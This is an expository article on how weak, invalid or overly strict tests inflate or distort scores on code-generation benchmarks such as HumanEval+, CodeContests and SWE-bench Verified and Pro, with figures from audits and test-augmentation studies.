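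In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 for a function that turns "a-b" into the list of whole numbers from a to b, and a single number into a one-item list. The function it wrote does this, but stops with an unhelpful error message on "1-2-3", "-3-5" and an empty string. They count these as defects, although the one-line request does not mention such inputs.

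They also measured how often tests for vague requests are unfair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote tests for short requests like this one, and a separate handwritten suite determined which programs were correct. The model's tests rejected 33% of the correct programs when it saw only the request and an instruction to cover edge cases, but none when it also saw a full list of rules, so edge-case tests based on a vague description are evidently partly guesses.

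Researchers disagree about how much this affects HumanEval+. Haeri and Ghelichi found that its tasks rarely produce omissions of this kind, so they wrote their own vague requests. Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering*, say that HumanEval's flaws persist in HumanEval+. One of their examples is HumanEval task 47, whose description gives the median of −10, 4, 6, 1000, 10 and 20 as 15 instead of 8. ChatGPT also answered 15 when they asked it in December 2023, which suggests that it had memorized the task.

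Koohestani and colleagues also say that benchmark variants with more tests took their expected outputs from the original, faulty solutions. This is not true of HumanEval+, since Liu and colleagues rewrote those solutions.

HumanEvalNext is a manual revision of HumanEval that took more than 100 hours, plus 16 hours of review by a second person. Ten open models scored on average 31.2 points lower on it than on HumanEval and 19.9 points lower than on HumanEval+. These figures don't measure how many wrong programs HumanEval+ misses, because the revision made some tasks harder and the models wrote new programs for the revised descriptions. Measuring that directly would require grading the same programs with both suites.

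In *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language*, Uniyal, Singh and colleagues rewrote MBPP's descriptions to remove ambiguity and graded each program against several sets of tests instead of one. Using several sets can allow for more than one reasonable interpretation of a description, which a larger single set cannot do.

### Scores of newer models

*IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) gives base and extended scores for two leading models from late 2025. In the last column of the table, every program that fails the extended tests counts as wrong.

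| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Points lost | Wrong programs that passed the base tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 88.4% | 76.2% | 12.2 | 20 of 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 98.8% | 93.3% | 5.5 | 9 of 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 100.0% | 94.5% | 5.5 | 9 of 9 |

The gap has shrunk by more than half because the newer models write far fewer wrong programs. The base tests are no better at catching them. They caught about half of GPT-4's wrong programs, 2 of the 11 from Claude Opus 4.5 and none from Gemini 3 Pro.

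Ambiguous tasks could account for a larger share of these recent failures than of GPT-4's. Even if all five tasks that Tanaka and colleagues set aside as ambiguous were among GPT-4's 20 additional failures, 15 would remain. The same five tasks could explain more than half of Claude Opus 4.5's nine additional failures. The extended tests may also pass some incorrect programs, because the tests are finite and many are small variations on the same seeds.

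In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tested six models on HumanEval, and task 132 was the only one that all six failed. The task is to decide whether deleting some characters from a string of square brackets can leave a properly matched sequence in which one pair sits inside another. They concluded that the models had mistaken it for the more familiar task of checking whether brackets balance. But Tanaka and colleagues list task 132 among those whose original reference solution fails the extended tests, so the benchmark's own solution may partly explain the failures.

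The gap on MBPP is still wide. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 96.8% on the base tests and 83.9% on the extended ones, a loss of 12.9 points, or 49 tasks. Faulty tests may explain much of this. Eval-Arena found 36 of the 378 tasks that none of its models solved under the extended tests, compared with 9 under the base tests. MBPP's tasks are meant for entry-level programmers, so a task that no model solves is more likely to have a bad test or an unclear description than to be very difficult. If Claude Opus 4.5 also failed the 27 additional unsolved tasks, they would make up more than half of its loss. On 22 tasks in MBPP+, better models tended to do worse, which may also point to faulty tests.

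Gemini 3 Pro's MBPP scores are harder to interpret. It scored 71.2% on the base tests, below the 73.5% scored by a small model with 7 billion parameters in the same report. Since Gemini 3 Pro passed every base test in HumanEval, its low MBPP score probably reflects a problem with the format of its answers or the way the evaluators ran the model.

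## Building tests that reject wrong contest solutions

HumanEval and MBPP have a reference solution for each task but no collection of programs known to be wrong, so researchers mostly judge their tests by comparing them with larger suites. Programming contests allow a more direct measurement because sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder run every submission on their own tests and publish the verdict. CodeContests, the collection that Li and colleagues built for AlphaCode, has about 920 human submissions with verdicts per training problem on average. Anyone who writes a new test suite can run it on these submissions and measure the share of correct ones it accepts (the true positive rate) and the share of wrong ones it rejects (the true negative rate).

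The sites' own tests are harder to get than their verdicts. Codeforces, for example, does not fully display tests longer than about 400 characters. Researchers therefore have to write many of the tests themselves.

### AlphaCode's audit

The 30% figure for HumanEval comes from a larger audit in 2022. Li and colleagues checked four sets of tests in the same way, reading one passing program for each of 50 problems. One of the sets came from APPS, an earlier collection of problems from contest sites.

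| Tests | Tests per problem | Programs sampled per problem | Passing programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 200 | 30% | – |
| CodeContests, raw | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

All of these percentages are false discovery rates, so they depend on the model and the number of samples as well as on the tests. Suppose that 10 of a million samples for a hard problem are correct and that the tests reject 99.999% of wrong programs. About 10 wrong programs will still pass, so about half of the passing programs will be wrong. The 4% figure also comes from a small audit, in which two of 50 programs were wrong, so the true rate could be as high as about 14%.

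Li and colleagues made two changes to the raw version. First, they created new test inputs by flipping bits, adding to or subtracting from whole numbers, and swapping or changing characters in existing inputs. They ran each new input through 30 correct submissions and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They stopped after 200 new tests or 10 hours of computing time per problem. Second, they dropped problems from the validation and test sets that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same answer. Without this filter, a program could pass some problems by always printing "YES".

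These changes removed most wrong programs but left many slow positives, which made up 42% of the passing programs in the final audit. Suppose a problem allows up to 100,000 numbers and a program compares every pair. It makes about 5 billion comparisons on the largest input, which is too many for a typical limit of a few seconds, but only 4,950 on a list of 100 numbers. Mutation is poorly suited to catching such programs because it mostly changes an input's values, not its size, and the original data lacked the long inputs.

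### Wrong programs that AtCoder accepted

The sites' verdicts are not always right either. In *Who Judges the Judge* (2023), Liu, Han and colleagues ran additional random tests on 541,552 submissions that AtCoder's tests had accepted, covering 939 problems. They found at least one wrong submission for 43.4% of the problems (Hort and Moonen's *Codehacks*, 2025, gives this figure as 43.1%). They released the wrong programs, with inputs that expose them, as the *TrickyBugs* dataset (2023).

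The 43.4% is a share of problems, and the share of accepted submissions that were wrong is far smaller. It is about 0.6% if each of the 3,440 faults the study found was in a different submission. The average problem had 577 accepted submissions, so even this low rate is enough to affect a large share of the problems.

Standard measures of test quality did little to reveal the weakness of AtCoder's tests. The tests had executed every line of 88.2% of the wrong submissions and every branch of 78.9%, and they had a perfect mutation score for 32.5%.

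Some submissions that a contest site labels correct are wrong. When researchers use the site's verdicts to score a new test suite, a strong suite that rejects these submissions will appear to have a slightly lower true positive rate than it really does.

### Generators, validators and checkers

Newer suites replace mutation with small helper programs that a language model writes for each problem. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this method to rebuild the tests for 11,690 CodeContests problems. One Codeforces problem shows what the helpers do. The input is a string of 2 to 100 digits, which a solution has to split into groups of two or three, separated by hyphens. For 549871, both 54-98-71 and 549-871 are correct.

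The generator is a program with adjustable settings that produces test inputs. Before writing it, the language model reads the problem, lists the limits on the input, and thinks of mistakes that contestants might make. The model also writes about 20 commands that run the generator with different settings. For the digit problem, these might produce strings of 2, 3, 99 and 100 digits. In a published example about a garden laid out as a grid, the settings can give every square the smallest or largest allowed value, or put the important squares in the corners. Running a command again with a new random seed gives another test of the same kind. The generator can also produce inputs too long for a model to write out, such as a network with a million points, and these expose slow programs.

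The validator checks that each input obeys the problem's rules. Here it would reject a string of 101 digits or one that contains a letter. If an input fails, the model receives the error message and corrects the generator. A reference solution then produces the expected output for each valid input.

The checker determines whether a program's output is correct. If a problem asks for 549871 to be split into groups of two or three digits, 54-98-71 and 549-871 are both correct, but a direct comparison with a stored answer of 54-98-71 would reject 549-871. A checker can instead remove the hyphens, compare the digits with the input, and confirm that every group has two or three digits.

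Wang and colleagues also ran their validators on the 1.18 million tests that Li and colleagues had generated by mutation, and only 67.1% were valid. Thirty correct submissions may all treat a forbidden input in the same way, so their agreement does not guarantee that the input is allowed. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems that Wang and colleagues examined, the old tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. They attribute this to invalid tests and to the lack of checkers for problems with several right answers. Li and colleagues could not have noticed it in their audit because they only read programs that had passed. The old tests also rejected at least 90% of the wrong submissions to these problems, but a true negative rate means little on its own, since a suite that rejects every program has a rate of 100%.

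Models make mistakes in the helper programs too. Wang and colleagues run each validator and checker on the examples in the problem statement, but this does not reveal a rule that the model has overlooked. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, found several such errors in CodeContests+:

- The checker for the digit problem deletes spaces before it examines the output, so it accepts "5 4-98-71". It also ignores a hyphen at the end.
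- In a problem about memory blocks, the validator rejects blocks of size 1, which the problem allows. A program that fails only on such blocks would pass.
- In a problem about a social network, the validator allows about two million pairs of friends, although the stated maximum is 100,000. A correct program could run out of time on such a test.

To find errors like these, Shi and colleagues had a language model try to make each helper fail. For a validator, the model looked for a forbidden input that the validator accepted and an unusual but legal one that it rejected. For a checker, it looked for a wrong output that passed and a right one that failed. Whenever the model found such an error, it rewrote the helper. Human experts had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems.

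### How the suites compare

Wang and colleagues scored the tests in CodeContests and CodeContests+ on 1.72 million submissions, with up to 100 correct and 100 wrong ones per problem. They counted the problems whose tests reached a given threshold for both the true positive and true negative rates. The smallest version of CodeContests+, which averages 25 tests per problem, had over 80% more of these problems than the original, which averages 101 tests. The largest version, which averages 98 tests, had almost twice as many of these problems as the original.

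Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeContests-O*, measured average rates on a larger pool of about 11 million submissions.

| Suite | Tests per problem | True positive rate | True negative rate | False positive rate (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 96 | 85.18% | 81.52% | 18.48% |
| CodeContests+, smallest | 25 | 85.68% | 86.03% | 13.97% |
| CodeContests+, largest | 97 | 83.84% | 89.35% | 10.65% |
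| CodeContests-O | 40 | 89.37% | 90.89% | 9.11% |

CodeContests+ uses about a quarter as many tests but lets through 14% of the wrong submissions instead of 18.5%. Raising the number of tests from 25 to 97 catches more wrong submissions, but it also rejects slightly more correct ones, because a faulty helper or a tight time limit can make a correct program fail any of the added tests.

To build their own suite, CodeContests-O, Cai and colleagues had GPT-5 write a first set of tests and ran them on labeled submissions. They then showed the model which wrong submissions had passed and which correct ones had failed, and had it revise the tests, for up to three rounds. The first set already had a true negative rate of 89.42%, so the feedback raised that rate by only 1.5 points. It raised the true positive rate by 3.3 points.

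True positive rates vary a lot with how researchers select and judge submissions. If CodeContests rejects at least 90% of correct submissions on 4,000 of 10,166 problems, its average true positive rate in Wang and colleagues' experiment cannot be much above 65%. Cai and colleagues measured 85% for the same suite, but only after discarding submissions that were labeled correct yet failed the public tests. It is therefore safer to compare rates within one experiment than across papers.

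Shi and colleagues ran a third comparison on 2,000 problems. Half have one right output per input, and the other half need a custom checker. They used only C++ submissions, removed invalid tests from every suite, and judged outputs for the second half with their repaired checkers. Their suite, CodeContests++, adds tests aimed at wrong programs that CodeContests+ accepts.

| Suite | True positive rate, one right output | True negative rate, one right output | True positive rate, custom checker | True negative rate, custom checker |
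|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 98.96% | 76.33% | 84.73% | 77.69% |
| CodeContests+ | 96.02% | 85.72% | 96.62% | 84.04% |
| CodeContests++ | 95.86% | 96.31% | 96.38% | 96.05% |

On problems with one right output, f falls from 24% for CodeContests to 14% for CodeContests+ and 4% for CodeContests++. Almost all of the drop from 14% to 4% came from the added tests. On problems with custom checkers, repairing the validators lowered the true negative rate of CodeContests+ from 82.18% to 82.08%, because some invalid inputs had happened to make wrong programs fail. Repairing the checkers raised the rate to 84.04%, and the added tests raised it to 96.05%.

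### Tests aimed at one program

Shi and colleagues took the idea for these tests from Codeforces, where contestants can "hack" each other's programs. A contestant looks for an input on which a rival's accepted program fails, and gains points for finding one but loses points for an unsuccessful attempt.

Hort and Moonen collected records of about a million attempted hacks, in which someone submits an input meant to make another person's program fail. Of these, 393,382 succeeded. Most successful hacks made the program give a wrong answer, and roughly a fifth made it exceed the time limit. About 15% of all attempts used an input that broke the problem's rules, so even people who can lose points for a failed attempt often need a validator to check their inputs.

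Each successful hack exposes a fault that the site's tests had missed. Hort and Moonen's dataset contains 288,617 hacks for 5,578 problems. They left out another 104,765 because Codeforces shortens long inputs in its records, which probably removed many of the hacks that exposed slow programs. A problem with no hacks may still have weak tests, since contestants may not have found the faults.

CodeHacker automates the process, targeting submissions that CodeContests+ accepts but Codeforces rejected. A language model reads the target program, runs it on small inputs, and calculates, for instance, whether an intermediate value will become too large for the program to store. It then writes a generator for inputs that should trigger the fault. An attack succeeds if the input is valid, the reference solution handles it correctly, and the target fails.

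One part of CodeHacker deals with programs that compare strings by their hashes. These programs treat two different strings as equal if they have the same hash. With about 4 billion possible hashes, roughly 75,000 random strings are enough for a 50% chance that two share a hash, but ordinary random tests would be very unlikely to include such a pair. Only about 0.4% of the submissions had this weakness, and CodeHacker broke all of those that did.

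With DeepSeek V3.2 as its language model, CodeHacker broke 64.83% of its targets. The rate fell to 23.76% when Shi and colleagues turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning. With GPT-5-Mini, CodeHacker broke 51.40%, or 46.60% when the model could not revise its attempts.

Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, introduced TestCase-Eval to measure test writing separately. It has 500 Codeforces problems from 2024, with 200 wrong human submissions for each. In one task, a model sees only the problem and writes up to 20 tests, which are scored on the share of wrong submissions they catch. In the other, the model also sees one wrong program and gets one attempt to write an input that makes it fail. Two human experts did both tasks for 20 of the problems.

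| | One general test | 20 general tests | One test aimed at a given program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56.2% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 95.7% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.3% | 80.0% | 36.5% |

Qwen3-32B, the best of the 19 models, almost matched the experts when it could write 20 general tests. Seeing the wrong program helped the experts greatly but did not seem to help the models, though this comparison is approximate because the second task used a selected sample of the wrong submissions. Qwen3-32B broke 52.2% of the programs that gave wrong answers but only 21.2% of those that were too slow, so tests written by models remain particularly weak at catching slow programs. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and CodeHacker's results suggest that newer models with tools and several attempts do better.

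### What a perfect score on known submissions means

AetherCode is a benchmark of 456 problems from leading student contests, including the International Olympiad in Informatics. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *AetherCode* that its tests accepted every correct submission and rejected every wrong one among more than 30,000 written by humans. Each problem had at least 5 correct and 20 wrong submissions.

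They began with a generator and a validator, which did not catch every wrong submission. They then recruited 67 contest programmers to write tests that would reject the wrong submissions that still passed. Specialists in setting contest problems reviewed the final tests for every problem.

The perfect true negative rate is therefore partly a result of how the tests were built. Given enough time, experts can write a test to catch each wrong program in any collection, so the suite will score 100% on it. The score shows that the tests catch a broad set of real mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often a new wrong program would pass.

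To estimate how well tests reject wrong submissions their makers have not seen, one could write the tests using some of the wrong submissions and score them on the rest. Small samples would still leave a lot of uncertainty. If a suite rejected all 20 unseen wrong submissions, its false positive rate on similar programs could still be as high as 14%. A perfect result on five correct submissions would leave even more uncertainty about the false negative rate. The reviewers' work may well have brought AetherCode's error rates far below these limits, but the 100% figures cannot confirm it.

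CodeContests++ has the same problem, because CodeHacker aimed its tests at wrong submissions from the collection that Shi and colleagues then used to calculate the 96% rates. Cai and colleagues also used labeled submissions to revise and score their tests, although their first set of tests did not have this advantage.

All of these suites use human submissions, but benchmarks grade programs written by models. Ma and colleagues found that human mistakes are more varied than model mistakes, so a suite that catches many human mistakes should also catch many model mistakes. It could still miss a mistake that models make often but people rarely make.

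### The effect on model scores

Shi and colleagues graded several models' programs twice, first with the original tests and then with CodeHacker's tests added. The last column gives an estimate of the original tests' f, calculated as in the earlier table for HumanEval.

| Model | Original tests | With added tests | Points lost | Estimated f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 81.6% | 1.7 | 9% |
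| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 78.6% | 76.5% | 2.1 | 9% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 78.4% | 76.7% | 1.7 | 7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 61.9% | 59.7% | 2.2 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 51.0% | 47.5% | 3.5 | 7% |

These losses are much smaller than the 12 points GPT-4 lost on HumanEval+, probably because the original tests were already fairly strong. They may be underestimates, since CodeHacker's tests target programs written by people. Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5-Mini swapped places, but the gap was only 0.2 points in each direction, too small to show which model is better. Shi and colleagues nonetheless present the swap as evidence that GPT-5-Mini is more robust.

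AetherCode's scores do not show how much weak tests inflate results, because its problems are also harder than those in most earlier benchmarks and there is no weaker test suite for the same problems to compare with. The best model in its 2025 evaluation, o4-mini-high, solved 35.5% of the problems with one attempt each.

Public tests for contest problems let through many more wrong programs than these grading suites do. *CP-Agent* (2026) examined 117 programs by a DeepSeek model that had passed all the public tests for problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark drawn from Codeforces, and found that 51 (43.6%) were wrong. A second DeepSeek model wrote extra tests, which rejected 40 of the 51 wrong programs but also 19 of the 66 correct ones. Of the 58 programs that passed both sets, 11 (19.0%) were wrong.

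## Tests taken from real software repositories

SWE-bench evaluates changes written by models using tests that developers wrote to confirm that their own changes to a project worked. Programming contest organizers, by contrast, write tests to separate correct programs from wrong ones.

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from an issue that the developers resolved with a pull request, a proposed change that others on the project review before merging. The model's answer is a patch, a set of edits to the code as it was before that change.

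OpenAI, which later published a screened version of the benchmark, describes two groups of grading tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the developers' change, so they check that a patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the change, so they check that a patch has not broken anything else. A patch has to pass every test in both groups.

Developers usually write a fail-to-pass test with a particular fix in mind, and reviewers who read the code can catch what the test misses. SWE-bench runs the test on patches the developer never saw, without any reviewers. The test may miss mistakes that the developer did not make. It may also depend on details of the developer's fix, such as a function name, that another correct patch would not share.

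### Wrong patches that passed

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined 251 patches that GPT-4 had produced using SWE-agent, a system that lets a model run commands and edit files. The patches had passed all their tests. Three of the researchers compared each patch with the developers' own.

| What they found | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fix | 32 | 12.7% |
| Incomplete fix | 37 | 14.7% |
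| Change to different files or functions | 9 | 3.6% |
| Solution already given in the issue or its comments | 82 | 32.7% |
| Correct fix | 91 | 36.3% |

They blame weak tests for the first three rows, which total 78 of the 251 successful patches, a false discovery rate of 31%. They also report that the agent's score falls from 12.47% to 3.97%, but much of that fall comes from removing the 82 patches whose solution was in the issue, and those patches may work correctly. Removing only the 78 patches would reduce the successes from 251 to 173, or from 10.9% of the tasks to 7.5%.

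People also make mistakes when they judge patches by reading them. A patch that changes a different file from the developers' patch is not necessarily wrong, and one published example of a wrong fix looks correct. The task was to let programs go backwards through an ordered set in Django, a framework for building websites. Aleithan and colleagues object that the model's patch reverses only the keys of a dictionary, while the developers' patch reverses the whole dictionary. But Django stores the set's elements as the dictionary's keys, and reversing a Python dictionary gives its keys in reverse order, so the two patches should return the same elements.

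By then OpenAI had released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software developers had screened for unclear descriptions and for tests that would reject valid fixes. The screening was not aimed at tests that accept wrong fixes, and Aleithan and colleagues judged 25 of the agent's 112 passing patches on these tasks (22%) to be wrong or incomplete.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests. They ran the new tests on each patch that had passed the original tests and on the developers' patch, and two of the researchers reviewed every case where the results differed. One task required the plotting library seaborn to fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test only covers values missing from both the x and y columns. One agent's patch removes missing values from each column separately and stops with an error if the columns then have different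 lengths, so it fails when a value is missing from x alone.

The new tests exposed weak tests in 26 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Of the 584 patches that had passed those tasks, 92 (15.7%) failed the new tests.

Some of the false positives came from the grading software. SWE-bench uses a parser to extract each test's name and result from a log, but the parser could not handle some entries that ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Repairing the parser exposed 79 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified, nearly as many as the new tests did.

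Yu and colleagues found 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had marked as passing, 169 in SWE-bench Verified and 176 in SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 tasks. Correcting these results changed the rank of 11 entries on the Verified leaderboard (24.4%) and 18 on the Lite leaderboard (40.9%). The top two agents on the Verified leaderboard became tied.

### Writing wrong patches to find weak tests

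In a larger search in March 2026, Yu, Cao and colleagues (*SWE-ABS*) collected 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the original tests. They extended the tests in two stages, using GPT-5 for most of the writing.

In the first stage, the model reads the issue, the developers' patch and the existing tests, and writes new tests. It then rewrites any that depend on incidental details, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, a program finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them. If the tests do not execute all of those lines, the model writes more tests.

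In the second stage, the model alters the developers' patch to create wrong patches that still pass the original tests. This is a form of mutation testing in which the planted faults resemble plausible misunderstandings of the issue. For example, in one task, a file reader must accept commands and the special value "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. The altered patch accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No". It still passes because the existing tests contain only the first two.

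Three language models then vote on whether each altered patch is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves like the developers' patch. GPT-5 writes a new test if a wrong patch passes the existing ones, and loosens the test responsible if a patch that behaves correctly fails.

The simplest step, adding a first set of model-written tests, had the largest effect, lowering the agents' scores by an average of 10.3 points. Adding tests for lines that had not run increased the drop to 11.3 points, and adding tests aimed at the altered patches increased it to 14.6.

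One of the Django tasks shows what the original tests missed. Django has a command that opens PostgreSQL, a database program, and the issue asks for a simpler way to give PostgreSQL the password. The new code has to put the password in an environment variable, a named piece of text that one program hands to another. These are the relevant lines of the two patches:

```python
# Developers' patch
if passwd:
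    subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)

# An agent's patch
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

The function `str` converts a value to text. The original test uses the password "secret", which is already text, so both patches do the same thing. But if the password in Django's settings is the number 123456, the developers' patch converts it to text and the agent's patch does not. Python then raises an error instead of starting PostgreSQL, because an environment variable cannot hold a number. The extended suite includes a numeric password, and 25 patches that had passed the original test failed it.

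Across the benchmark, the extended tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%). Of the 500 tasks, 251 had at least one rejected patch. Yu and colleagues also ran the earlier UTBoost tests on these patches, and those tests rejected only 105.

The last column of this table estimates the original tests' false positive rate, on the assumption that every rejection was right.

| Agent and model | Original tests | Extended tests | Points lost | Estimated f |
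|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE, Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 16.6 | 44% |
| live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 12.0 | 35% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 58.0% | 16.4 | 39% |
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 6.4 | 8% |

As on HumanEval, a larger share of the stronger models' wrong answers passed the tests. TRAE fell from first to fifth, and live-SWE-agent rose from second to first. All 30 agents changed rank, but their original scores were within 8.4 points of each other, so small differences were enough to reorder them.

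The tests for harder tasks were no better. SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks in four programming languages, and at the end of 2025 the best agent on its leaderboard solved 45.89% of them. Yu and colleagues applied their method to 150 of its tasks and found at least one wrong patch for 97 (64.7%), compared with 50.2% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Scores fell by an average of 16.5 points.

These two percentages are not quite comparable because the 150 tasks came from those that at least one agent had solved, while the 500 include tasks that no agent had solved and that therefore had no passing patch to reject. The results still show that a benchmark can be difficult for models even when its tests are weak.

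### Whether the rejected patches were really wrong

GPT-5 was given the developers' patch when it wrote the new tests, so the tests might reject valid alternatives. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and found this problem in 53. One of these tasks concerned a crash in the testing tool pytest when it displayed a certain kind of data. The developers fixed the crash and also limited the displayed text to 42 characters. A new test required this limit, although the issue does not ask for one.

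They corrected the tests for the 53 tasks before calculating the results above. They also repeated the calculation without those tasks, and the extended tests still rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2% of the total. Even if a third of those rejections were unfair, about 10% of the passing patches would still be wrong.

Two other checks are less reassuring. Human reviewers agreed with the models' votes on 98 of 100 altered patches, but this checks the labels on those patches, not the tests written afterward. Two of the researchers also sorted 100 of the rejected agent patches by type of error, classing 47 as faulty logic and 35 as incomplete fixes. But the published categories don't include correct patches that a test wrongly rejected, so the exercise doesn't estimate how common such rejections are.

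Of the 500 tasks, 53 (10.6%) had at least one unfair test. Yu and colleagues call this figure a false negative rate, but that rate would be the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Measuring it would require running the tests on varied patches that reviewers had independently judged correct.

Some rejections also depend on how one reads the issue. The request about Django passwords does not mention numbers, but the developers' patch handles them. That is a reason to expect other patches to handle them too, though a reviewer could reasonably say that the new test checks something the issue did not ask for.

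### Tests that reject correct patches

The original tests contain unfair requirements too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had flaws in their tests or descriptions serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve as described.

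The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a particular implementation. One task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type information in its diagrams. The developers wrote a function called `get_annotation` for this, and the test file imports it by name. The issue does not mention that name, so if a correct patch calls the function something else, the tests stop with an error before they check the diagrams.

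In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. For example, the developers of sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues in one pull request. The task based on it describes only the third issue, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the issue they were given and failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, and the tasks that OpenAI did not audit may include more such cases. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research organization that runs its own tests of AI models, gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks have errors. As of September 2026, the page labels the benchmark "Flawed".

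If no model could solve the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9% when OpenAI wrote its statement. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. An unfair test can therefore favor a model that was trained on the developers' solution, and OpenAI found signs of such training in every leading model it examined.

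OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation after auditing SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review in which a researcher made the final judgments identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers identified 249.

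SWE-bench Pro had tests that were too weak as well as tests that were too strict. Weak tests were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the automated review. Yu and colleagues found wrong patches for a far larger share of the tasks in their sample, partly because they counted a task if even one patch failed a new test. OpenAI examined in depth only the 286 tasks that its first filter had flagged, and that filter could easily miss a task with weak tests if models seemed to be solving it.

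### How one benchmark can be too lax and too strict

A test checks only a few things, and they may be the wrong ones. The pylint tests require a specific function name, although any name would do, so they can reject a correct patch. A wrong patch that uses the required name can also pass, because the tests cover only the cases that the developers chose.

Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, tried to measure how often the tests in SWE-bench Pro wrongly accept or reject a patch. According to VentureBeat, it drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. The benchmark's tests had accepted 8.5% of the wrong patches and rejected 24% of the correct ones. Datacurve itself gives 8% and 25%. The sample is small, and a language model can misjudge a patch.

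At these rates, a model would score 0.76p + 0.085(1 − p), where p is the share of its patches that are correct.

| Patches that are correct | Score on the benchmark |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15.3% |
| 26% | 26.1% |
| 50% | 42.3% |
| 80% | 62.5% |

At these rates, the benchmark overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. Near 26%, the two errors cancel, so the score is about right even though many individual grades are wrong. The gap between the last two models shrinks from 30 points to about 20.

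Real models have different rates. A model whose correct patches fail 24% of the time could not score above 76%, but OpenAI reports a score of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. The best models may be better at inferring the details that the tests require, or may have memorized them.

Adding tests can catch incorrect patches that the original tests accepted, but it cannot recover any correct patches that they rejected. Yu and colleagues re-graded only patches that had already passed, so scores could fall but not rise. TRAE's stricter score of 62.2% is therefore not necessarily closer than its original 78.8% to the share of issues the agent resolved.

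### Asking whether a maintainer would merge the change

In an ordinary software project, a change must pass the tests, but a maintainer, someone responsible for the project's code, also reads it before accepting it. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five models. Without knowing whether a model or a person had written each patch, the maintainers said whether they would merge it and, if not, why.

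The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, roughly half of the model patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the tests.

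The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the issue or broke other code, and others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. METR's figure therefore does not measure the share of passing patches that are incorrect, though it supports the finding that many passing patches have real faults. METR also points out that the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

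The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI audited tasks that a model often failed, which may explain why its findings seem hard to reconcile with this result. Also, an unfair test doesn't change the grade of a patch that has a real fault.

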